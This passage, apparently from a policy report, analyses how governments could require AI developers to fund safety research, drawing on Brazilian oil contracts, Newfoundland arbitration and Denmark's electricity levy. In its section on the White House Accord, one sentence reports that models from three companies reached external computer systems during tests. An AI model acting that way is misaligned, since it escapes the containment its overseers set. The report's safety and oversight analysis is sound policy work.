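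The supply of chips is not completely fixed either. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term contracts show that a developer can get more compute quickly if it pays enough. Under the duty, it would rent a little less of the most expensive compute, and the shortage would push prices up slightly. If customers and suppliers each changed their quantities by 1% in response to a 1% price change, each side would bear half the duty.

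The chip maker Nvidia could afford to absorb part of the cost by charging less, as it earned $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in its last financial year. But it would have little reason to, because other buyers would take the chips that frontier developers declined. Epoch AI concludes in a separate analysis that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

The shortage may end as developers receive the capacity they have ordered, but that would not necessarily help them pass on the duty. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments will cut its prices rather than leave chips idle. Customers would start to pay more only when developers signed new contracts, found the business less profitable and ordered less capacity. For several years, most of a small revenue duty would probably come out of developers' margins, whether capacity was short or in surplus.

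When a high margin comes from scarcity, the public benefits because a duty can take part of that margin without reducing the service customers receive. But a duty on sales makes serving customers slightly less profitable and doesn't apply to internal work, so a developer that can move chips freely between the two has a small extra reason to use them for capability research.

### Would AI become a regulated monopoly?

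All of this assumes that several developers will go on competing. Some scholars doubt it. An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. If *C*(*q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *q*, the condition for two companies is

*C*(*q*₁ + *q*₂) < *C*(*q*₁) + *C*(*q*₂).

High fixed costs can produce this result. Suppose a developer must spend $20 billion a year on research to stay at the frontier, and each task costs another 10 cents. One company that handles 100 billion tasks a year has an average cost of 30 cents per task. If two companies split those tasks equally, the average cost rises to 50 cents, because each company must spend the full $20 billion on research.

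Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, argued that some machine-learning services fit this description, particularly where development and computing costs are high and each new user makes the service better. He saw a precedent in the regulation of railways, power grids and telephone networks. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected a tendency towards natural monopoly only among the most capable models, with intense competition among models behind the frontier.

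The sums involved support them. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) calculates that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Few new companies could raise that much. A leading developer may also be able to use its models to build better ones. Anthropic wrote in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing as a claim that the company will lose to rivals unless it automates its research. If that is right, a small lead could grow until nobody else could catch up.

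So far the market has not behaved like a natural monopoly. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but by mid-2026 it was probably earning more. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year. Customers still move between developers when a better model appears. Vipra and Korinek's prediction about models behind the frontier has been more accurate, as open-weight developers offer cheap alternatives that many companies can host.

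A large market also lowers the cost per task of duplicated research. If customers in the example wanted a trillion tasks, one company's average cost would be 12 cents and two companies' would be 14. Having two companies would remain as much of a disadvantage as before only if fixed costs grew as fast as sales. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose almost fivefold, while its revenue rose twelvefold. These figures cover one company in a year of extraordinary growth, so they are not conclusive, but they weaken the claim that the market has room for only one company.

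If a single developer did win, a government could set its tariff and include safety research among the approved costs. The regulator would first have to decide how much capability research was necessary. Unlike the cost of an electricity network, which depends largely on where customers live, the cost of staying at the AI frontier depends on what other developers spend, so a developer with no rivals might need much less. If the regulator included chips in the asset base, the company would also earn more by buying more of them. An 8% return on $100 billion of chips would be $8 billion a year.

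Some scholars who favour public control propose measures other than tariffs. Vipra and Korinek want competition authorities to keep the frontier open to challengers, and regulators to set standards for qualities such as safety and reliability. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) covers the supply chain from chips to applications. Its remedies include separating businesses at different stages, requiring suppliers to treat customers equally and creating public alternatives. A government could adopt any of these measures without giving developers the right to recover their research costs from customers.

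Even with an approved tariff, a company would be sure of recovering the cost only while customers kept paying. Customers of a regulated AI company could switch to an open-weight model, as factories could switch from pipeline gas to oil, unless the company's models were so much better that customers had no real alternative.

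## What did governments grant in exchange for the duty, and what could they grant AI developers?

Like AI developers, oil producers have no regulator that sets their prices, and a producer that asks for 1% more than the world price will not find a buyer. Brazil's oil companies still spend 1% of the revenue from their best fields on research. They accepted this duty in the contracts that gave them the right to produce the oil, and that right is worth much more to them than the research costs.

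### The state owns the oil

Brazil's constitution makes oil deposits federal property and gives the federal government a monopoly on extracting them, so a company needs the state's permission to produce oil. The oil regulator, the Agência Nacional do Petróleo (ANP), auctions this permission one block at a time. Under ANP's model contract, the *Concession Agreement for Oil and Natural Gas Exploration and Production* (2026), the winning company pays a signature bonus and provides a financial guarantee for the exploration it has promised to do. In return, it gets the right to explore the block and sell what it finds. The contract also adds other duties, such as buying from Brazilian suppliers.

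The company still depends on the state after it signs the contract. ANP must approve its plan for developing a field and its annual production programme, and the company may later want an extension.

### Brazil's 1% clause

According to IBP's *The RD&I Clause in the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2024), the research duty is meant to provide a permanent source of money for science and technology. TB Petroleum's *ANP initiates consultation on revision of the technical regulation* explains that a company with a concession owes the 1% only on fields where it also pays "special participation", an extra levy on very productive or profitable fields. The levy ranges from 10% to 40% of a field's net revenue, depending on how much the field produces, how deep the water is and how long it has been producing. Companies owe neither the levy nor the research money on small or ageing fields.

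Two other kinds of Brazilian oil contract have no such trigger. Under production sharing, the company gives the state part of the oil and must spend 1% of gross revenue on research. Under a 2010 transfer of rights to Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, the rate is 0.5%.

A company whose field has gross revenue of 20 billion reais in a year must spend 200 million on research. According to ResourceContracts, an online library of oil and mining contracts, it has until 30 June of the following year to do so. The contract also determines who does the research, and ANP's *Manual Orientativo* (2025) gives each group's share of the money.

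| Contract | Universities and research institutes | Brazilian companies | Oil company's own laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions, auction rounds 1–10 | At least 50% | Up to 50% | Up to 50% |
| Concessions, rounds 11–13; first production-sharing round | At least 50% | At least 10% | Up to 40% |
| Concessions from round 14; production sharing from round 2 | 30–40% | 30–40% | Up to 40% |
| Transfer of rights | 100% | None, except in joint projects | None |

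Of the 200 million reais, a company with an early concession must give at least 100 million to universities and institutes and can spend the rest in its own Brazilian laboratories. Under a recent concession, the institutes get 60 to 80 million, and Brazilian companies also get 60 to 80 million. All the work must take place in Brazil.

ANP tries to stop companies from counting work they would have done anyway. A geological survey does not qualify if it fulfils an exploration promise the company has already made, or if it covers only areas under contract. For a software project, the company must show that it faced a technical obstacle that existing knowledge could not overcome. A safety research mandate would need a similar test, because AI developers already check their models before release and could relabel those checks as research.

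Institutes generally own the laboratories they build with the money and can use them to work for other oil companies, so the benefit extends beyond the company that paid.

The company reports its spending to ANP, which inspects it every year. A 1999 law lets ANP fine oil companies for breaking their obligations, and a company that seriously breaches its contract can lose the concession. Losing the concession is a much more powerful threat than a fine, because no company would risk a field that earns 20 billion reais a year to avoid spending 200 million on research.

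The state also pays part of the cost if the company can deduct the research from its taxable profit. At Brazil's combined corporate tax rate of 34%, deducting 200 million reais of research spending would cut the company's tax by 68 million and leave it with a cost of 132 million.

### Why the duty does not stop production

Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel. One field can produce it for $40, including a normal return on the money invested, and another for $69.50. Rent is profit above what the company needs to stay in business, so the first field earns $30 a barrel in rent and the second earns 50 cents.

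A 1% duty on both fields would cost 70 cents a barrel. The company would still want the first field, which would earn $29.30 a barrel in rent, but it would not develop the second, which would now lose 20 cents a barrel. Brazil avoids this by exempting fields that pay no special participation. The duty is a percentage of revenue, but this exemption confines it mostly to fields with enough rent to pay it.

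Unlike an electricity distributor, the producer pays the cost itself, out of its rent. It keeps pumping because stopping would cost it much more than 70 cents.

The trigger's one flaw is that once a field produces just enough for the company to owe a little special participation, the company must also spend 1% of the field's entire gross revenue on research. On quarterly revenue of 1 billion reais, crossing the threshold adds a research duty of 10 million reais, which gives the company a small reason to stay below it. Applying the duty only to revenue above the threshold would remove this sudden increase.

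The state may end up paying for the research even without a tax deduction. If bidders expect an oil block to earn them $1 billion more than they need, and expect the research duty to cost $50 million over its life, they will bid no more than $950 million. With enough competition, the treasury collects $50 million less in signature bonus than it would without the duty. Companies bear the cost if the auction is less competitive, or if the state imposes the duty after they have bid.

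### The obsolescing bargain

Governments are strongly tempted to impose the duty after a company has invested. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, called this problem the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company builds anything, it can take its money to another country, so the government offers generous terms. Once a mine or an oil platform is built, the company cannot move it and everyone knows whether the project is a success, so the government can demand more.

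Suppose a platform costs $5 billion and brings in $1 billion a year for ten years after operating costs. At an 8% return, that income is worth $6.7 billion at the outset, so the company will build if the state takes no more than about a quarter of it. Once the platform is built, the company will keep producing even if the state raises its share to 60%, because it still gets $400 million a year and would get nothing by closing. But it will have lost $2.3 billion on the investment, and other companies will consider that loss when deciding whether to build platforms of their own.

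Investors try to protect themselves with stability clauses. Some exempt a project from later tax increases, while others let the state change its laws but require it to restore the company's expected return. Such promises make investment safer, but they can prevent a government from responding when a field turns out to be far richer, or far more polluting, than expected.

Brazil's contracts give oil companies little protection against new taxes. The 2008 model concession, which ResourceContracts summarises, obliges the company to obey Brazilian tax law. In 2023, for example, the government taxed crude oil exports at 9.2% for four months. The research duty has been more stable because its rate is set in the contract. When Brazil wanted more of the money to go to domestic companies, it wrote the new shares into contracts for later auctions.

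ANP sets the detailed rules in Resolution 918 (ANP, 2023), which it can amend without reopening the contracts. By July 2025 it was consulting on changes (ANP, 2025). Fixing the rate but keeping the rules adjustable seems sensible for AI, because nobody can say now which safety research will be useful over the next twenty years. Raising the burden on existing projects is riskier. After Newfoundland's offshore board tightened its research requirements for fields already in production, two oil companies took Canada to arbitration.

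AI developers' bargaining power would not fade in quite the same way. A data center cannot move, but its chips lose much of their value within a few years, and a developer that wants to stay at the frontier must keep buying more. A government that controls the supply of new chips would therefore keep its leverage, whereas one that grants a thirty-year lease on land gives up most of its leverage immediately.

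### What a grant to a developer would have to be worth

A company accepts a duty in exchange for a benefit only if the benefit is worth at least as much as the duty costs. If *G* is the yearly value of the grant, *d* the rate of the duty and *R* the company's revenue, the condition is

*G* ≥ *d* × *R*.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, a 1% duty would cost it $678 million a year. Devoting a third of its research spending to safety would cost around $8.8 billion, less what it already spends on that research. The benefits that governments can offer vary greatly in how well they would offset these costs.

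### Export licences and chips

The US government has already traded permission for a share of revenue in the chip industry. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

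These arrangements had serious legal problems. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it was based on the value of their cargo, not their use of the harbour. A percentage of chip sales looks even less like payment for a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The companies' agreement to pay does not obviously give an agency a power that Congress has withheld. The companies had little reason to sue, however, because the deal reopened a large market.

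In January 2026 the administration took another route, imposing a 25% tariff on some advanced chips entering the United States and exempting those meant for American data centers. Chips on their way from Taiwan to China had to pass through the US for testing, so they owed the tariff as imports. An import tariff fits the text of the Constitution better, though a court might still treat it as a tax on exports.

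Requiring the money to be spent on research would avoid some of these objections, since the treasury would receive nothing. But chip exporters would pay instead of AI developers. If China bought $10 billion of chips a year, a 25% share of sales would raise $2.5 billion for safety research, while Chinese developers with no safety duty would gain $10 billion worth of computing equipment. Because the safety fund would grow with those sales, it could do more harm than good.

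Export controls can also apply to the models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the administration used them to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) points out that this effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime, with no due process for the company and possibly no sound legal basis. By autumn Anthropic was selling a later version, Fable 5.1.

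Permission to release a model would easily pass the value test, because a developer that can't sell its best model loses far more than 1% of its revenue. Officially, no such permission exists. The administration's June order on testing models before release explicitly creates no licence or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". A government could not fairly attach a research duty to a permission that has no published rules, because a developer would not know what it had to do and officials could waive the duty for companies they liked.

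Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that governments grant access to advanced chips instead. A company would have to accept government oversight before it could accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. The oversight would include risk assessments, security standards and tests of the finished model. Belfield thinks this is practical because regulators would have to watch only five to ten large companies, and because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each kind of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

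Belfield does not propose a research duty, but a government could add one to the conditions. It would suit AI better than a share of revenue in one respect, because the state would control the resource developers find scarcest. A developer applying for 100,000 chips could promise to use 5,000 of them for safety research. The proposal depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing. Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken the case for it, since a company could then train a dangerous model with fewer chips than the rules cover.

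Another difference is that Brazil owns the oil it grants access to, while the US government doesn't own Nvidia's chips. To grant access to chips, the government would first have to ban companies from buying them without a licence. That would require a law from Congress, unless the president relied on emergency powers that were not written for this purpose.

### Land, power and tax relief

The US government owns a great deal of land that it can lease to AI developers. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The government can write conditions into a lease, much as Brazil does in a concession. President Biden planned to do this in a January 2025 order, which attached conditions on power, security and the evaluation of models developed on federal sites. President Trump revoked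 the order six months later.

But developers can build on private land, so a federal site is worth only what it saves in time and power costs. A research condition on a lease should probably depend on the chips installed at the site, because a developer would build elsewhere if the condition covered all of its revenue. Many developers rent their data centers from cloud companies, and in those cases the lease would have to require the cloud company to pass the condition on to its tenants.

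A quick connection to the electricity grid may be more valuable than land, but no single government body controls it. Utilities, regional grid operators and state regulators all have a say, and FERC oversees interstate transmission. In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, the federal government secured a promise from AI companies to pay for grid upgrades, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). Amazon's cloud business was among those that signed. The pledge makes sense because the companies pay for costs that their own data centers cause. Safety research has no such connection to the grid, so a utility regulator would struggle to justify demanding it.

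Tax relief is a simpler way to attach a condition. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would deny AI data centers bonus depreciation unless they met a green building standard. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit immediately instead of over several years.

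A company that buys $10 billion of chips and deducts the full cost immediately saves $2.1 billion in tax at the 21% federal rate. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $420 million a year. The total is the same, but at an 8% interest rate those savings are worth about $1.8 billion today. The immediate deduction is therefore worth roughly $290 million more, or 2.9% of the cost of the chips. A company would accept a research duty of 1% of its chip spending to keep the immediate deduction.

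Congress could adapt Warner's approach by requiring a minimum amount of safety research instead of green certification. But a company without taxable profit gains little from a faster deduction, and when a developer rents its chips, the chips' owner gets the benefit. The lawyers thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended.

### Government contracts

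Government buyers can refuse to deal with a company that does no safety research, but their contracts are too small to persuade a company to accept a duty on all its revenue. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if Anthropic received the full amount in a single year, a 1% duty on all its revenue would cost more than three times that amount, so the company would do better to give up the contract.

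A 1% research duty on revenue from a $200 million contract would be easy for a developer to accept, but it would fund only $2 million of research. The government could get more by buying the research directly.

Defence procurement offers one useful precedent. When the Pentagon reimburses a supplier's costs under a contract, it lets the supplier include some of its own independent research in the overheads it charges. Taxpayers therefore fund research that the supplier chooses, much as electricity customers fund a distributor's projects. This arrangement would not help much with AI models, because developers normally sell them at commercial prices that do not depend on their costs.

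### Protection from lawsuits

A limit on liability could be worth far more. Congress used one to start the American nuclear power industry. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what a reactor operator would owe after an accident and required the operator to carry insurance in return. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would have protected AI developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their models if the developers published technical information about the models.

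Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage. Its expected liability is $1 billion a year. A $10 billion cap on liability would reduce that to $100 million, saving the developer $900 million a year, enough to cover Anthropic's 1% duty. If the accident could do only $11 billion of damage, the same cap would save $10 million a year, and the developer would refuse the exchange.

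The cap is therefore most valuable to a developer when its models are most dangerous, which is when the public should be least willing to grant it. In the first case, victims would lose $900 million a year in expected compensation in return for $678 million of research, and the developer would have less reason to prevent the accident. The exchange could still be worthwhile if the research greatly reduced the risk, or if the company could not have paid $100 billion anyway. But a government would need a good estimate of the danger to set a fair price, and it does not have one.

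### Overriding state law

Several states have passed safety laws for frontier AI, and developers would like a single national rule, which only Congress can reliably give them. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (April 2026) reported on the administration's attempts to discourage state laws by other means, such as making states' broadband funding depend on their AI rules. These measures pressure states but don't cancel their laws.

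A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act comes closer to such a concession than anything else in American AI policy. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan negotiated it as an exchange. States could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, frontier developers would publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo regular outside audits. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre that would run the system. Bullock considers it the best federal framework proposed so far. But Bullock also thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override too many state laws.

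None of the duties Bullock describes requires research. Lawmakers could add a minimum share for safety research, but developers' willingness to accept it would depend on how much they value the override of state laws. The state laws now in force seem easy to comply with. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a brief, general account of how it manages risk. Most of the override's value would come from preventing stricter laws, so developers would value it most if they expected states to pass such laws soon.

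Because the override would end after three years, developers would need Congress to renew it, and legislators could ask for more research in return if the first period had gone well. An override without an end date would leave Congress with nothing further to offer. ARI's plan would give developers less to begin with. A company that met the federal standard would automatically satisfy equivalent or weaker state rules, but states could still set stricter ones. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress extended it.

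### The White House Accord

The nearest existing bargain between the US government and AI developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains no legal grant. President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Models from three of the signatory companies had recently reached external computer systems during tests.

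*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it independently, and a committee of independent board members should make sure the company fixes any problems.

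The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is looser. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

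In return, the companies received a political benefit. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to the incidents. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The companies got no licence, subsidy or protection from lawsuits, and the accord's text mentions that future laws might turn its measures into requirements. The government can therefore withdraw its side of the bargain whenever it likes, and so can the companies.

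The accord reserves no compute, staff or money for safety research. A company could keep every promise and still spend less on such research than it did the year before. Better monitoring might require some research, but each company decides how much. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that developers can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

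It could still prepare the way for a mandate. An auditor with access to a company's internal systems might later check how much compute went to safety research, which outsiders can't see today. That would require auditors who are willing to displease the company. Discussing an Illinois law under which developers pay for their own audits, Bullock argues that auditors would compete to be the least troublesome unless a regulator licensed them and set rules on conflicts of interest. Companies also hire their own auditors under the accord.

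Any later mandate would also need penalties large enough to deter developers. Another of Warner's bills would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to new models at least 21 days before release, with fines starting at $100,000 a day. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day, so it could pay the minimum fine for a year with less than five hours' revenue. To deter a company of that size, courts would have to impose much more than the minimum.

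### Conditions that American law allows

Congress has wide power to regulate national markets, so it could probably require every frontier developer that sells in the United States to do safety research without granting anything in return. An agency can impose a research condition only if a statute allows it, and a statute can also forbid one, as the export fee ban shows.

The Constitution also limits what governments can demand in exchange for a benefit. When a landowner applies for a building permit, anything the government demands in return must relate to the harm the building would cause and be roughly proportional to it. The Supreme Court developed this rule in *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994) and applied it to demands for money in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). A county can ask a company building a data center to pay for a wider road, but it would have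 a much harder time defending a demand for research on deceptive AI models, because those models would be equally dangerous wherever the data center stood.

The Court has also distinguished between benefits a government gives and activities that people may pursue anyway. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it ruled that the government could not make raisin growers surrender part of their crop without compensation as a condition of selling the rest, because selling raisins was not a special government benefit. A developer could make a similar argument about selling AI models. The comparison is imperfect because the growers had to hand over physical property, while a developer would only have to spend money, which courts let governments require much more freely. The argument would be stronger if the mandate forced developers to give trade secrets to their rivals.

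A lease on federal land or a government contract raises fewer problems, since the government is dealing with its own property and money, but a condition about speech can still be unconstitutional. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court barred the government from requiring groups that received AIDS funding to adopt its view of prostitution. A grant could pay for safety research and require the developer to hand over the results, but it should not require the developer to endorse the government's opinions about AI.

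The government is on the safest legal ground when it attaches conditions to land and contracts, which are worth the least to developers. Permission to release models, access to chips and an override of state law are worth more, but all three require Congress to act.

### Developers that need no grant

Even a lawful and generous offer leaves out companies that do not want it. Google has its own chips, data centers and advertising profits, so it would lose little by turning down a federal site or contract. A liability cap in the United States would not help Moonshot or DeepSeek with the models they develop in China.

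Companies would be most likely to accept a research duty if they needed the benefit most or already did enough research to comply. A developer that did very little research would face the highest cost and have the best reason to refuse. It could then undercut the companies that accepted, as gas suppliers outside the Gas Research Institute undercut the institute's members.

A control on advanced chips would give developers fewer ways to avoid the duty, since every frontier developer needs those chips. A law that imposed the duty on all developers selling in the United States would have the same effect. Congress could still offer to override state laws as part of that legislation, which would help win the industry's support and the votes to pass the bill. Companies that disliked the bargain would still have to do the research.

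## What happens when the payer can move or sells across borders?

Electricity grids and oil fields cannot leave the country that regulates them, so energy regulators rarely had to worry about payers moving abroad.

Governments' control still had limits. Foreign investors owned parts of some oil fields and could challenge the government under trade treaties, and one country's wind farms could supply power to another country's factories. Newfoundland and Denmark changed their research charges partly because of international rules.

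### Newfoundland adds a duty to working oil fields

Hibernia and Terra Nova, two oil fields off Newfoundland, began producing in 1997 and 2002. Canadian law required their operators to do some research and training in the province but set no amount. The offshore board had approved each project's benefits plan, which explained how the project would help the local economy.

In November 2004 the board set the amount operators had to spend on research and training in the province, as a percentage of revenue based on the Canadian oil industry's average. The board made this spending a condition of permission to keep producing and backdated the requirement to April. Because the companies had already built their platforms, this was a clear case of the obsolescing bargain.

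Hibernia's operator challenged the rules in Canadian courts, but the province's Court of Appeal ruled for the board in 2008 and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case. A purely Canadian company would have had no further recourse. But Murphy Oil and Mobil, part of ExxonMobil, were American investors in both fields, so the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) let them take Canada to international arbitration, where they claimed about C$66 million.

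The Government of Canada's *NAFTA* case summary describes the companies' two main arguments. The first was that Canada had treated them unfairly by changing the rules. The tribunal rejected this in 2012 because Canada had never clearly promised not to introduce such a duty. Their second argument relied on NAFTA's ban on certain performance requirements, which are conditions a government places on how an investor runs its business. One banned condition was a requirement to buy or prefer local services.

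Canada replied that research was not a "service" in this sense, and that companies could do the work themselves without buying anything. The tribunal rejected both arguments, finding that the rules in practice required local spending and that a service could count even if a company provided it to itself.

Canada's stronger defence was that, when it joined NAFTA, it had exempted its offshore oil laws from the ban, along with later rules made under them. Two of the three arbitrators held that a later rule also had to be consistent with the benefits plans the board had already approved, and that the 2004 rules were not. The third, Philippe Sands, dissented in part. *From Regulatory Chill to Regulatory Concussion* (2013), a post on ABLawg, the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, called the majority's reading of the exemption "absurdly narrow".

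### The price of the Newfoundland rules

The tribunal compensated the companies only for research they would not otherwise have done. If the rules required C$7 million of spending and a company would have spent C$4 million anyway, its loss was C$3 million. The majority also declined to estimate future losses. In 2015 the tribunal awarded C$13.9 million to Mobil and C$3.4 million to Murphy, plus interest, for 2004 to 2012. Canada asked an Ontario court to set the award aside, lost, and paid in 2016.

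The award did not cancel the research duty, so Mobil's losses continued and it brought a second case. According to the Government of Canada, Mobil first claimed more than C$20 million for 2012 to 2014, and the new tribunal later let it add losses up to 2047, when the projects were due to end. The two sides settled in February 2020, for C$35 million according to Mobil's lawyers, Norton Rose Fulbright (2020). With the earlier awards, Canadian taxpayers repaid the companies about C$52 million of their research spending, before interest and legal costs.

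Five weeks before the settlement, the federal and provincial governments limited the duty to 0.5% of project revenue, retroactive to 2017. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Competitiveness and Regulatory Certainty in Research and Development Expenditures* (2019) explains that the industry average had risen from 0.46% in 2009 to 0.74% in 2015 and would have reached 1.42%. The main cause was the fall in oil prices, which had reduced revenue. On revenue of C$1 billion, the limit cut the duty from C$14.2 million to C$5 million.

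The governments said the ceiling would also help Canada meet its trade obligations. The timing suggests that Mobil's claim influenced them, but low oil prices gave them a good reason to act anyway. The duty remained, and 0.5% was still more than the 0.3% of revenue that a group of large oil producers had spent on research worldwide.

The tribunal objected to the requirement to spend locally. A duty that let Mobil do the research in Texas would probably not have broken the ban on preferring local services. Brazil also requires its oil companies to do their research in the country, but it has avoided treaties that let investors bring such claims, which may help explain why its clause has lasted. A local requirement has little value for AI safety, because a method for detecting deception in a model works equally well wherever someone invents it.

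American investors can no longer bring new claims like Mobil's against Canada, because the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 ended that right between the two countries after a transition period. Other treaties still contain similar bans, so a government that wanted foreign AI developers to fund local laboratories would first need to check its own treaty commitments.

### Denmark moves its research charge to the state budget

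Denmark collected research money through its electricity network, much as California does. When it opened its electricity market in 1999, it made the companies that ran the transmission system responsible for research on cleaner generation. The programme, later called ForskEL, cost DKK 130 million a year. Customers paid for it through a charge known as the PSO, which mainly funded subsidies for renewable power. Danes used roughly 32 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the research cost them about 0.4 øre per kilowatt-hour (an øre is a hundredth of a krone). The full PSO charge for companies was 21.1 øre per kilowatt-hour in early 2015.

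The European Commission objected to how Denmark spent the money from its PSO levy, a charge on electricity. A Danish factory paid the levy on all its electricity, including power from a wind farm in Sweden, but only Danish wind farms could receive the subsidies. *Update PSO levy* (2015), a Danish government note from the Center for Climate and Energy Economics, explains that the Commission thought this discriminated against foreign producers, which EU treaties forbid taxes from doing.

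Denmark first tried a small remedy, agreeing to auction subsidies for 20 megawatts of solar power and open 2.4 of them to projects in at least one neighbouring country. That satisfied the Commission only until the end of 2016. That November, most parties in parliament agreed to phase out the charge and pay for renewable power from the state budget. Energi-, Forsynings- og Klimaministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om elforsyning* (2016), the energy ministry's bill, closed ForskEL from January 2017 and gave the same DKK 130 million to another public energy research programme.

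EU law forced Denmark to change the PSO charge, but the government also wanted cheaper electricity. *Højere vækst gennem afskaffelse af PSO-afgiften* (Energi-, Forsynings- og Klimaministeriet, 2016) estimated that abolishing the charge would cut companies' electricity costs by about 25% and household prices by about 10%. The Commission's complaint was about subsidies for generators, and ForskEL ended largely because the same charge funded it.

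Budget funding has since varied a good deal. Finansministeriet, the finance ministry, put energy research grants at DKK 521.7 million in the 2024 budget. The same budget line fell to 224.1 million in the ministry's *Forslag til finanslov for finansåret 2026* and rose to 359.1 million in its *Forslag til finanslov for finansåret 2027*. These figures show how much a yearly budget can change, which a fixed charge was meant to prevent. They cover more than ForskEL's old work, so they do not show that Denmark spends less than it did.

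An AI levy could face the same legal objection if foreign developers had to pay into a fund that only domestic laboratories could use. Opening the grants to foreign researchers would help. Letting each developer spend the money on its own research would also help, because the levy would then not tax imports to subsidise local competitors.

### What an AI developer can move

In the 2015 note, Danish officials also answered an unnamed IT company's questions about what it would pay. They expected the charge to fall to about 13 øre per kilowatt-hour by 2020. At that rate, a company that used 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year would still have owed DKK 130 million a year, as much as ForskEL's entire budget. The IT company did not qualify for Denmark's discount for energy-intensive industries. The officials also compared Danish electricity prices with those in Sweden, Germany and other countries.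 A company that has not yet built anything can make the same comparison and choose the cheapest place.

An AI developer's most valuable product, its trained model, is also the easiest to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send it abroad in about 27 minutes, though export controls may forbid the transfer. The developer can change its legal home within months, although tax rules and shareholders may make this expensive. Researchers can move too, but some will refuse, and others will need visas. The developer can train its next model in any country with enough chips and electricity.

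Data centers are much harder to move. A developer could ship its chips abroad, but it couldn't use them until it had a building with enough power and cooling. Contracts for electricity and computing often last for years. A developer that leaves the United States will also still want to sell to American companies.

Most of this equipment is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also shows a US lead, with 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That count is a poor measure of AI capacity, though, because a data center can be a small server hall or a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

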